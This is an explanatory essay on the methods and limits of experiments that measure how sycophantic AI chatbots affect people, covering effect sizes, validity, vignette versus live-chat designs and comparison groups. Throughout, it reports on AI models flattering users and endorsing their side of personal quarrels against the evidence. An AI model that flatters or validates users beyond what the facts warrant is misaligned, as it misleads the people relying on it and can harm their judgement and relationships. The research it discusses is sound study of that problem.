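# Methodological limits of human-subject studies on the effects of AI sycophancy

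## What the experiments try to show

AI sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user more than the facts or the situation warrant. For *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026), Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 106 researchers in this and related fields, and 89% of them said training was the main cause. Developers tune chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after acknowledging that the model was sycophantic.

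Early research on sycophancy looked only at the models, putting questions to them and counting how often they gave way. Since 2025, a second line of work has studied the people who use them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported that people who had interacted with a sycophantic AI felt more certain they were right in a quarrel, less willing to repair it and more eager to use the AI again. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed people for three weeks and reported lower satisfaction with their social lives. Getting from results like these to the claim that flattering chatbots do people lasting harm takes several inferences, any of which can fail while the others hold.

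### Agreeing with a claim and affirming a person

The simplest form of sycophancy is agreeing with a false factual claim. In an example from *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney and the AI agrees, an error that is easy to check. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines this kind of sycophancy formally, with c as the user's claim, y as the model's answer and y* as the true answer. Agreement is sycophantic when y = c but c ≠ y*, and genuine when y = c = y*. For example, a model that agrees with a user that 18 − 12 = 5 is being sycophantic, but its agreement would be genuine if the user had said 6.

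Affirmation of a person is harder to measure. Cheng and colleagues use the term social sycophancy for a model's general affirmation of users, including their actions, perspectives and self-image. Suppose a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the AI answers "You did what's right for you". The AI contradicts the user's statement but still affirms the user. Such a case has no y*, so researchers need another standard for what response the situation warranted. Cheng and colleagues used the judgements of strangers, including readers of a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Their later reply to a critic, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, grants that any single human standard is imperfect, because people expect different amounts of agreement from an editor, an assistant and a neutral adviser.

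*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) treats validation as a problem only when it becomes excessive. Warmth alone does not count as sycophancy, since someone who tells a chatbot about a miserable week may reasonably expect some sympathy.

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several different behaviours, so two experiments that both expose people to "sycophantic AI" may be exposing them to quite different things. Of the experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed, 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts agreed only weakly when rating 24 specific behaviours (a reliability of 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Tests of models also give different results. SycEval, which checks whether a model gives way to factual objections, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers, while ELEPHANT, which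 checks for social validation, ranks Gemini as the least.

Ye and colleagues point out that California's bill SB 1119 defines excessive sycophancy by its result, as behaviour likely to impair a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. Sycophancy in this sense is harmful by definition, so an experiment cannot test whether it is harmful.

### How the standard experiment works

Most of the experiments follow the same plan. For example, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) recruited 200 people through Prolific, an online platform for finding paid study participants, and randomly assigned each to one of four versions of the same model. The versions differed in their system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before the user types anything. One prompt put accuracy ahead of agreement, another called for gentle support, and a third called for agreement even when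 it conflicted with the facts. The fourth version had no special instructions.

Before each conversation, participants gave their opinion on a policy, such as making the four-day working week standard, and said how confident they were in it. They chatted with the AI for up to seven turns, answered the same questions again, and rated the AI on respect, trustworthiness and satisfaction. Naveed and Fain found that participants rated the accuracy-first version lower on respect and satisfaction than the other three. People who talked to it were also more likely to lose confidence than people who talked to the version without instructions. But the researchers found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions.

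Other studies vary the format and the comparison group. In a vignette study, participants read a written scenario and answer as if they were the person in it; in a live-chat study, such as Naveed and Fain's, they hold a real-time conversation. The comparison group may get a critical AI, a neutral one, an ordinary commercial model or no AI at all. Many of the experiments are short. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) paid its 557 Prolific participants $1.10 each. At the $12 an hour that Ibrahim and colleagues paid, that would cover five and a half minutes.

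Random assignment makes the comparison informative. If people picked their own chatbot, self-assured people might pick the flattering one, and their self-assurance afterwards would not be evidence that the chatbot had any effect. Random assignment doesn't depend on self-assurance or any other trait, so the groups start out alike on average, even in traits that nobody thought to measure. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* notes that this guarantee can lapse if people drop out or if people in one group influence people in the other.

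### Reading the numbers

Preregistration means filing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, so that researchers cannot quietly search the results for something that worked. For instance, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,500 people. The researchers took its 30 decision tasks from earlier work by others, which kept them from choosing tasks likely to produce an effect.

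In the live-chat study by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic AI raised people's sense of being in the right by an average of 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.26. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed the interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average difference. Zero lies well outside this interval, so chance is a poor explanation for the result. But the interval accounts only for chance, not for errors caused by a misleading question or unusual participants.

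The standardised effect, d, is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. Suppose that participants rate the statement "I was in the right" from 1 to 7. The group with the sycophantic AI averages 5.0, the comparison group averages 4.4, and the standard deviation is 1.5. Then

d = (5.0 − 4.4) / 1.5 = 0.4

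If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the first group would outscore a random person from the second about 61 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. Ibrahim and colleagues reported that social satisfaction was 5.70 with a neutral AI and 5.51 with a sycophantic one, a d of 0.20, which corresponds to about 56 times in 100.

Because d has no units, readers can use it to compare studies that used different scales. It doesn't measure whether the outcome matters, and its size depends on the divisor. For outcomes measured repeatedly, Ibrahim and colleagues averaged each person's answers over the weeks and divided by the spread of those averages. Averages vary less than single answers, so the same raw difference produces a larger d.

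### What random assignment leaves open

Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, write causal claims in the form "α causes β in γ". Here that might be: sycophancy (α) makes people surer of themselves (β) among ordinary users of chatbots (γ). Researchers never get hold of α, β and γ directly. They have A, the particular thing they did; B, the particular thing they recorded; and C, the people, place and date. A well-run randomised experiment can establish that

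E[B | A, C] − E[B | not A, C] ≠ 0

where E stands for the average. In words, whatever the researchers did changed whatever they measured, among those people at that time. The claim they want to make is the same formula in Greek letters:

E[β | α, γ] − E[β | not α, γ] ≠ 0

Getting from the Latin letters to the Greek ones takes further assumptions, and random assignment does not supply them.

An experiment has internal validity if the AI's behavior caused the measured difference between groups. Random assignment protects internal validity, but it would still fail if, for example, the people most annoyed by a critical AI left before the final questions.

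Construct validity means that the labels α and β fit what the researchers did and measured. Schwitzgebel's earlier blog post *Three Faces of Validity* (2021) gives an example in which students who drink dark roast in the evening set off more motion sensors at night than students who drink decaf. The two drinks may differ in tannins as well as caffeine, and movement doesn't necessarily mean disrupted sleep. Sycophancy can also combine several components, and a study that doesn't separate them can't show which one caused an effect. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rathje and colleagues separated validating language from one-sided facts. The validation mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while the one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme.

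External validity is how far a result holds for other people, settings, systems and times. A result would lack it if American volunteers reacted to GPT-4o in a way that long-term users of a newer model do not.

Methodologists disagree about whether internal validity takes priority over construct and external validity. Donald Campbell, who wrote some of the founding work on the subject, called internal validity the basic minimum because researchers learn nothing from a confounded experiment. Esterling and colleagues reply that a general causal claim needs all three, and that with internal validity alone a researcher knows only that something caused something. The dispute hardly matters for the sycophancy experiments, because random assignment gives most of them reasonable internal validity. The serious doubts are about whether they correctly label what they manipulate and measure, and how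 far their results generalize.

### From an answer on a screen to lasting harm

To get from a standard experiment to the conclusion that sycophantic AI does people lasting harm, a reader has to accept seven claims.

1. The sycophantic AI in the experiment behaves like the products people actually use, in the kind of exchange they actually have (see "Imagined scenarios and live conversations").
2. Sycophancy produced the difference between the groups, rather than, say, the harshness of the AI that the other group got (see "What the sycophantic AI is compared with").
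3. The answers reflect what participants believe, and not what they think the researchers hope to hear (see "Whether participants guess what the study expects").
4. Beliefs and intentions carry over into conduct, so that someone who reports little wish to apologise goes on not to apologise (see "Stated intentions and observed behaviour").
5. The participants resemble the users whom the conclusion is about (see "Who takes part in the studies").
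6. The effect outlasts the conversation, or builds up with use (see "One session and repeated use").
7. The result leaves people worse off. "Evidence from people's ordinary use of AI" looks for signs of this outside experiments, and "Designing a study that could establish lasting harm" works out how to test it.

A chain of claims like this can be much less certain than any single claim in it. If each of the seven claims had a 90% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all seven were true would be 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%.

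Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment shows that a sycophantic transcript isn't enough to infer that the user's decision was distorted. Participants faced decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away, said which way they were leaning, and in some cases talked to an AI before choosing. The AI was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it and using a flattering tone in all 30 tasks. Most of the 249 experts the researchers polled expected it to push people further the way they already leaned. Instead, it drew people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with people who had no chat. A more sycophantic version weakened this effect. The researchers think the useful information in the AI's advice outweighed the flattery. The result may not carry over to personal matters such as a quarrel with a spouse.

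### A shift, a lasting change and a harm

Writers on sycophancy often confuse three conclusions that need different evidence. A momentary shift is a difference between groups in the answers they give just after using the AI, and a single session is enough to show it. A lasting change is a difference that remains after exposure to the AI has ended, so researchers have to measure again later. A harm is a loss to the person or to others by some standard, such as health, money or friendships. To show harm, researchers have to measure that loss and defend the standard.

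A temporary shift can still do harm, because one message sent while feeling self-righteous can end a friendship. A lasting change may also be harmless, as when a chatbot persuades someone who has spent years apologising to a bully to stop. That person has become less willing to repair a relationship but is probably better off.

The published claims often do not keep the three separate. Cheng and colleagues measured answers after a single exchange but ended their summary by calling for the protection of users' "long-term well-being". *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, states in its one-sentence abstract that sycophantic AI distorts "social judgments and behaviors", although the main outcomes were judgements and intentions. In Stanford's account of the work (2026), Cheng worried that people would lose the skills for handling difficult social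 situations. That worry is sensible, but the experiments did not measure a slow loss of ability.

Ibrahim and colleagues came closer by measuring people repeatedly over three weeks. They refer to "lasting effects" but leave open whether those effects would grow or level off over months of use. Participants with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one. That is arguably a small harm in itself, but they spent no less time with other people and their emotional well-being was no worse.

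## Imagined scenarios and live conversations

Cheng and colleagues tested people in both of the usual formats, so their work is the best evidence of how much the format matters. Of their 2,405 participants, 1,605 took part in two vignette studies (2a and 2b), in which they read about someone else's quarrel and then a single reply. The other 800 discussed a conflict from their own past in a live chat (Study 3). Compared with a critical AI, a sycophantic one shifted people's certainty and willingness to make amends in the same direction in all three studies, but the effects were much smaller in the live chats.

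News coverage can obscure the difference between imagined scenarios and live conversations. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* says the researchers recruited more than 2,400 people to chat with AIs, but two thirds of them did not chat with one.

### The vignette studies

The researchers took their four stories from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole. In each, the top comment judged the poster to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o sided with the poster. In one story, a man told his family about his wife's pregnancy at the home of a sister-in-law who had miscarried three weeks earlier. In another, a fifteen-year-old announced at her birthday dinner, in front of her mother's relatives, that her aunt was the one who had raised her. In the other two, a mother berated her sister for asking a teenage niece to cook dinner, and a rich relative's gift of a Cartier ring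 and a designer purse upset the recipient's mother.

The sycophantic reply was GPT-4o's own defence of the poster. For the critical reply, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o turn that defence into a condemnation, using the Reddit commenter's arguments but keeping the original style. Participants read one story and one reply, then wrote down their impressions and a message to the other person in the quarrel. Next, they rated how right their behaviour had been, from 1 to 7. They also rated three statements about repair: that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged these ratings into one score.

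Each vignette study also varied a second feature. In Study 2a (804 people), half of the replies were neutral and machine-like and half were warm and chatty. Study 2b (801 people) reused the neutral replies, but the researchers told some participants that another person had written them. Neither change significantly affected how right people felt or how willing they were to repair things, but people trusted a reply more when they thought a human had written it.

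### The live study

In Study 3, the researchers showed recruits four examples of everyday friction, such as visiting an ex's art show without telling one's partner, or leaving a sibling off the guest list for a small party. Only people who had been through something "very similar" could continue. This requirement removed 881 of the 1,713 recruits, and another 32 failed an attention check.

The remaining 800 described their conflict and their side of the story, then discussed it over eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o. System prompts instructed the sycophantic version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the critical version to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Both versions had to stay polite and empathic. Participants then answered the same questions as in the vignette studies.

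### Comparing the effects

The table gives the difference between the sycophantic and critical groups in each study, in points on the seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The values of d are approximate because they are based on standard deviations estimated from the intervals, assuming groups of equal size.

| | Study 2a (vignette) | Study 2b (vignette) | Study 3 (live chat) |
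|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Approximate d | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Approximate d | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

The figures for Study 2a describe the machine-like replies. Averaged over both styles, the differences were 2.04 and −1.45.

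The live effect on feeling in the right was half the size of the effect in Study 2a, and the live effect on repair was little more than a third. These differences alone do not show that vignettes exaggerate and that a realistic setting corrects them, because the effects on feeling in the right also differ by 0.52 points between the two vignette studies, which used the same stories and, in the neutral style, the same replies. The gap between Study 2b and the live chats is also 0.52 points. Some of the difference between 2a and 2b may be chance, since their intervals overlap, but it is still a reason not to read too much into a half-point gap between separate studies.

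Cheng and colleagues also reported each effect as a percentage of the critical group's average, so the averages themselves can be calculated. In the live study, sycophancy raised the average rating of being in the right by 1.04 points, or 25%, so the critical group must have averaged about 4.2. The same calculation gives 3.3 for the critical group in Study 2a and 3.6 in Study 2b. The sycophantic groups averaged 5.3 in Study 2a, 5.1 in Study 2b and 5.2 in the live study.

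People who were told they were right rated themselves almost the same whether the quarrel was imaginary or their own. Nearly all of the shrinkage in the effect came from people who were told they were wrong, who accepted much of the blame for a stranger's behaviour but noticeably less for their own. For repair, the critical group's average fell from about 5.2 in Study 2a to about 4.7 in the live study, while the sycophantic group's rose from about 3.7 to about 4.2.

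### Why realism may not explain the smaller effect

Within each study, the researchers randomly assigned people to sycophantic or critical replies, but not to a vignette or a live chat. The two formats differed in several other ways, any of which could have changed the size of the effect.

One difference between the vignettes and the live study is whether the person had done anything wrong. The vignettes describe behaviour that Reddit users had condemned, and the critical replies repeated the commenters' arguments, which were often good. For the live study, the researchers chose low-stakes situations in which a reasonable person could take either side, and the AI had only the participant's version. Calling someone morally unacceptable for keeping a party small is weak criticism, and participants may have discounted it. If so, the effect was smaller in the live study because the criticism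 was weaker, and it would also have been smaller in a vignette about the same party.

In the vignette studies, sycophancy moved people away from the crowd's verdict. The live study had no such verdict to compare against, so its effect can't be interpreted the same way, and the group with the critical AI may have ended up further from the truth than the group with the sycophantic one.

Participants in the live study also had a personal stake. A reader loses nothing by conceding that the man in the pregnancy story behaved badly. Someone discussing an argument they had with their sister knows the history, has probably settled on a version of events, and has a reputation to protect. This difference is consistent with the finding that criticism had less influence in the live chats. It is harder to reconcile with the sycophantic groups' nearly identical ratings, because people might be expected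 to enjoy praise for their own conduct more than praise for a character's.

The difference in length probably works in the other direction. Participants in the vignette studies read one paragraph from the AI, while those in the live study had eight turns with it. If longer exposure strengthens the effect, the other differences must have reduced it by more than the table suggests. But eight turns also gave people time to argue back, and an AI instructed to hold its position may have come to seem stubborn.

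About half of the recruits for the live study left at screening because they could not recall a conflict close enough to the examples. Those who stayed remembered a quarrel well and may have gone over it many times, so their opinions of it may have been harder to shift. The vignette studies did not need participants who remembered such a quarrel.

Finally, repair may no longer have been possible. Each vignette stops while the other person is still upset, so an apology is an obvious next step. A remembered conflict could be years old, and the participant might have apologised long ago or lost touch with the other person. They would then have little reason to agree that they should do something about it, whatever the AI said. Such participants make the two groups look more alike. The effect on repair did shrink more than the effect on feeling in the right, as one would expect if old conflicts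 were part of the reason. The instructions may also have contributed, since they told both versions of the AI not to suggest any action, including an apology, unless the user asked about it.

The type of conflict affected people's answers. In an analysis by Cheng and colleagues, participants who discussed excluding someone were 0.67 points more willing to repair things than those who discussed meddling in someone else's business, a larger gap than the 0.49 points between the two versions of the AI. The 0.67-point gap is a difference in people's general willingness, not in how much the AI influenced them, and adjusting for the type of conflict left the AI's effect almost unchanged. But the four types of conflict in the live study were fairly similar to one another, and none resembled announcing a pregnancy in front of someone who has just miscarried.

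### What vignettes do well and what they lose

Vignettes give researchers more control than live chats. Everyone in a given group who read the pregnancy story saw the same words, so the researchers could put two different labels on one reply and be sure that nothing else had changed. They could not have done this in live chats, because each conversation develops differently. The stories also came with a verdict, so the researchers could tell which group was closer to common opinion. And because the conflicts are imagined, participants don't leave with a new grievance against someone in their own family. The live study did carry that kind of risk, so the researchers avoided serious conflicts and told participants at the end that the AI's stance had been part of the experiment.

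The drawback is that participants had to guess how they would feel. Their average age was 38, and some had to imagine being a fifteen-year-old girl at her birthday dinner. They couldn't ask the AI a question, add a detail it had missed or tell it that it was wrong.

Four stories are also a small and unusual selection. The researchers picked cases in which GPT-4o sided with a poster whom the crowd had blamed, but Cheng and colleagues found that AI models do this in about half of the cases where the crowd blames the poster. The vignettes can therefore show how people respond when a chatbot defends bad behaviour, but not how often users would encounter this. The wording of the stories may also matter. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University points to research in which changing the pronouns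 or tone of such a story could reverse a model's advice.

### Testing vignettes against real behaviour

Social scientists have used vignettes for decades, and some have checked the answers against what people really do. Their results make more sense with a distinction between levels and effects. Suppose that people who imagine a situation misjudge their own response by some amount e. The difference between the two groups in a vignette study is then

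reported effect = true effect + (e in the sycophantic group − e in the critical group)

If everyone in a study overstates their willingness to apologise by one point, each group's average is too high, but the difference between the groups is still correct. Some errors may well be this uniform. For example, Leunissen, De Cremer and colleagues found in *Forecasting errors in the averseness of apologizing* that wrongdoers expect apologising to be more unpleasant than it turns out to be. Such an error distorts the comparison only if the AI's reply changes its size.

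The best evidence in favour of vignettes comes from Switzerland, where some towns once held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant and voted in secret. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) asked 1,979 Swiss citizens from those towns to judge invented applicants, and compared the results with the real votes. The most accurate of the several formats they tested showed two applicants side by side in a table. Its estimates of the effect of each characteristic, such as education or country of origin, differed from the real effects by an average of only two percentage points.

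The levels were much less accurate. The same format predicted that voters would reject 21% of the applicants, but they had rejected 37%.

A single written description, the format most like the one in Studies 2a and 2b, did worse. Nine of its 21 estimated effects differed significantly from the real ones. In the referendums, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands, but this gap was largely absent from responses to the single vignettes. Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that people weren't paying much attention, as 72% of those who read single vignettes accepted every applicant they saw. Careless answers like these pull estimated effects towards zero, so vignettes don't always exaggerate effects. Participants in Studies 2a and 2b had to write about the story before rating it, which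 may have kept them more engaged.

One reason not to rely too heavily on the Swiss result is that the real decision already resembled a vignette. Voters read a short description of a stranger and marked a ballot, which is a different kind of task from deciding whether to phone one's brother after a bad Christmas.

Other comparisons have been less encouraging. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 applications to employers in Germany and recorded the responses. Eight weeks later, they surveyed the same employers about nearly identical applicants. The survey results did not match the employers' behaviour well, even after the researchers filtered out people who answered carelessly or gave socially desirable answers.

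Pickett (2025) objected that the two experiments were not nearly identical. They used different names and photographs for the applicants, different values for three of the characteristics, and different conditions of anonymity, so the survey format may not have caused the mismatch. In their reply, *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments*, Forster and Neugebauer (2025) stood by their call for caution. Pickett's objection applies more strongly to any comparison of Studies 2a and 2b with Study 3, because those studies differed in far more than names and photographs.

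Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, compared people's responses to hypothetical requests with their later response to a real one. In 2022, people in Hungary rated how willing they would be to give researchers their social media data in various hypothetical studies. Nine months later they received a real request. Of the 769 people in the analysis, 62% consented and 21% donated their data. The correlation between stated willingness and donation was 0.28. Only about 35% of those who had given the highest possible rating donated, as did nearly 8% of those who had given a zero.

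Stated willingness and actual donation also had different predictors. People with an open personality said they were more willing to donate but were no more likely to do so, while education predicted donating but not willingness. Kmetty and Stefkovics note that the effects of what they varied in the vignettes, such as the size of the payment, might still hold for actual donation, but they did not test this. Donating was also laborious, since people had to download their files and upload them again, so the gap between what people say and what they do may be smaller for something as quick as an apology.

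None of these researchers studied advice from an AI, but their results give some reason to trust vignette studies on the direction of an effect and much less reason to trust them on its size. Cheng and colleagues found the same direction in their live study, so that finding is fairly secure, but the claim that sycophancy moves people by two points on a seven-point scale is not.

### How live the live chats were

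The live study is closer to ordinary use than the vignettes are, but it still differs from it. People usually open a chatbot because something is bothering them. These participants came to earn $4 for about 20 minutes, and the researchers asked them to recall a conflict that resembled one of four examples. Some may not have thought about the conflict for years, and may not have wanted advice.

The AI opened the conversation with a scripted question, kept to one topic, and ended the chat after eight turns. Outside the study, a user can ask one question and leave, or come back the next morning with a screenshot of the latest text message. The AI in the study also had no earlier conversations with the participant, while a regular user's chatbot may have many details about the sister from previous chats. Calacci told Scientific American that models tend to become more sycophantic the longer someone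 interacts with them. If so, an eight-turn conversation with no earlier history may understate the problem.

The model's stance on who was right was also artificial, since it was set before the participant typed anything. To check that this was realistic, Cheng and colleagues had commercial models, including GPT-5, write the next reply in the participants' conversations. The commercial models endorsed the users' actions about as often as the sycophantic version did, and far more often than the critical one. This is good evidence that the study did not exaggerate the flattery of the chatbots people were using in 2025, but it is imperfect because the earlier turns had already set the tone of the conversations.

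The critical version is less common in real life, where few people use a chatbot instructed to find them morally unacceptable. Study 3 also had no neutral version to compare it with.

### Giving the same dilemma in both forms

To isolate the effect of the format, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the dilemma the same. De Cremer, Pillutla and Reinders Folmer did this for apologies in *How Important Is an Apology to You?* (2011). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Apologies Aren’t as Good as People Imagine They’ll Be*, volunteers had 10 euros to keep or give to a partner. The experimenters tripled the money, so the partner received 30 euros, but the partner gave back only five. Some volunteers then received an apology, while others imagined receiving one. Those who only imagined it valued it more. Since both groups had played the same game and suffered the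 same loss, the gap is good evidence about the effect of imagining.

A similar experiment on sycophancy could begin by recruiting only people with an unresolved quarrel and having each of them write an account of it. Before going further, they would rate how right they had been and say whether they had already apologised. A separate panel would read the accounts and judge who was at fault. The researchers would then make three random assignments:

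- whether the participant continues with their own quarrel or imagines being the author of someone else's;
- whether they read a single reply or have a live chat;
- whether the AI affirms or criticises.

Everyone has passed the same screening, and each quarrel appears both as a real experience and as a story. The effect of the format is then a difference between two differences:

(live, affirming − live, critical) − (reading, affirming − reading, critical)

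With the figures from Study 3 and Study 2b, this formula gives 1.03 − 1.55 = −0.52, but that difference combines the effect of the format with the effects of everything else that differed between the studies. In the new experiment, it would reflect only the switch from reading to chatting. Comparing people who kept their own quarrel with people who received someone else's would show the effect of personal stake. Researchers could use the panel's verdicts to test whether criticism has more influence when the person deserves it.

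Chatting would still take longer than reading one reply. Adding a group that reads the full transcript of another participant's chat would help, because its members would see as many words without taking part.

An experiment like this needs many participants because a difference between two effects is harder to detect than a single effect. If answers varied as much as they did in Study 3, researchers would need about 1,300 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point change in the effect on feeling in the right. For repair, where answers varied more, they would need about 1,800. Cheng and colleagues recruited more than that across their three studies.

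Using participants' unresolved quarrels raises ethical problems that are harder to solve than the statistical ones. An AI instructed by the researchers will tell some participants that they are right to stay angry with someone they may see that evening. A review board might allow only minor disagreements, and the results would then apply mainly to those.

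## What the sycophantic AI is compared with

The experiment proposed above would still compare only two kinds of AI, one that affirms and one that criticises. All three studies by Cheng and colleagues also compare only two. A difference between two such groups does not show which AI influenced people, or whether both did. Changing the comparison group can change the size of the measured effect of sycophancy, and sometimes its direction.

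### Four comparisons

Researchers have used four main comparisons, and each suits a different question.

- **A critical AI** tells users they are wrong, or at least argues with them. The difference shows how much it matters which side the AI takes.
- **A neutral AI** discusses the matter without taking a side. The difference shows what affirmation adds to a conversation with an AI.
- **An ordinary commercial model** behaves as its developer left it. The difference shows what would happen if products became more sycophantic than they already are.
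- **No AI** leaves people to themselves. The difference shows whether they end up better or worse off for having consulted a sycophantic AI at all.

The numbers in the next table are invented. Each person in the five groups has had a quarrel with someone and rates, from 1 to 7, how willing they are to repair the relationship.

| Group | Average willingness to repair | Sycophantic group minus this group |
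|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic AI | 4.2 | |
| Critical AI | 4.8 | −0.6 |
| Neutral AI | 4.3 | −0.1 |
| Ordinary model | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| No AI | 3.8 | +0.4 |

In this made-up case, the sycophantic AI looks harmful compared with the critical one, harmless compared with the neutral and ordinary ones, and helpful compared with no AI, even though its users' answers are the same in every comparison. Talking to any AI makes people more conciliatory, criticism makes them even more so, and affirmation has almost no effect. A researcher who had only the sycophantic and critical groups would see a difference of −0.6 and would probably attribute it to the flattery.

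The right comparison depends on the decision being made. A developer choosing between two system prompts needs a comparison of those two prompts. A parent wondering whether a teenager should take a problem to a chatbot needs a comparison with no AI, and ideally with what the teenager would do instead, such as phoning a friend or searching the web.

### How much of the gap comes from criticism

Let S, N and K be the average answers of people who used a sycophantic, a neutral and a critical AI. Then

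S − K = (S − N) + (N − K)

Researchers who compare a sycophantic AI only with a critical one measure the effect of affirmation minus the effect of criticism. They cannot tell how much of the difference comes from each.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions, with 3,285 people in all, that compared sycophantic and critical chatbots with a control. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, had a short chat with GPT-4o, and rated both again. One group used GPT-4o without special instructions, a second used a version told to validate their views, and a third used a version told to question them.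 The control group chatted with the AI about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment (1,019 people) used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

The pet conversation is a well-chosen control. Participants in that group also spent time typing to a chatbot and rated their opinions twice, so neither activity can explain why the other groups differed from them.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with a control group, sycophantic AI made attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised certainty by 4.04, while disagreeable AI made attitudes less extreme by 2.28. Without the control group, the researchers would have seen only a 4.96-point gap in extremity between the two chatbots, and could not have known that 46% of it came from the disagreeable one.

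The third experiment (1,183 people, using GPT-5, Claude and Gemini) produced the finding, mentioned earlier, that one-sided facts do more than validation to make attitudes extreme. According to Iyer, a sycophantic chatbot that supplied facts left people with more extreme attitudes than a disagreeable one that also supplied facts. When neither chatbot supplied facts, their effects did not differ. We can't tell from this comparison whether favourable facts made attitudes more extreme or unfavourable facts moderated them.

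The live study by Cheng and colleagues had no middle group, so nobody knows how much of the gap came from the sycophantic AI and how much from the critical one. The two AIs also differed in more than their verdicts. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic responses were much less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or to consider that person's point of view. Someone who quarrelled with their sister, for example, may soften towards her just from hearing why she was upset. The people with the sycophantic AI would then look stubborn only because it hadn't reminded them of the other person's side.

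### Making an AI neutral

Cheng and colleagues list the lack of a neutral group among their study's limitations. They left one out because, when they tried neutral responses, people often took them as implicit approval. Someone who describes a quarrel and asks whether they were wrong is prepared to hear that they were. If the reply says that conflicts like this are difficult and that both people have feelings, the person may reasonably conclude that they did nothing wrong.

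Trained readers had this problem too. In the part of the project that measured AI models' sycophancy, two annotators sorted replies into explicit endorsement, implicit endorsement, neutral, and refusal to endorse. They agreed on only 49% of the replies. Agreement rose to 84% when they only had to distinguish explicit endorsement from refusal to endorse. Most of the confusion was between implicit endorsement and neutrality, the distinction that a neutral condition depends on.

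Ibrahim and colleagues made a neutral AI using two passes through GPT-4o. The first pass produced a reply under a system prompt that gave no instructions about whose side to take. Because models tend to be sycophantic by default, the second pass removed any remaining validating or affirming language. The researchers also built a challenging AI by inserting a hidden exchange in which the user asks the model to point out flaws and contradictions. All the versions had the same instructions on tone and format. The researchers checked the result with benchmarks, with another model as judge, and by asking participants how validating or challenging their AI had been.

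They chose this comparison to isolate the effect of affirmation, because affirmation and challenge may each have an effect. In their three-week trial, people who used the sycophantic AI felt more certain of their views than people who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people who used the neutral one. If the trial had compared the sycophantic AI only with the challenging one, it would have seemed to show that sycophancy makes people more certain of their views.

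Some small differences did appear after one conversation, even when the comparison was a neutral AI. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral AI and then thought about discussing it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through (d = 0.26).

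Ibrahim and colleagues suspected that flattery might leave users with a worse opinion of whoever they had quarrelled with, so they ran an additional preregistered study with 1,099 people. They measured blame, the outcome closest to those in the quarrel studies, after a single conversation about a conflict. Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more or make them less inclined to take that person's perspective.

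This null result deserves some weight. If half of the participants used each AI, the study had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.17, about two thirds of the effect on willingness to repair that Cheng and colleagues found in their live chats. But the two studies measured different outcomes. A person can feel entirely in the right about a quarrel and still not blame the other person much, for example because they think it was a misunderstanding.

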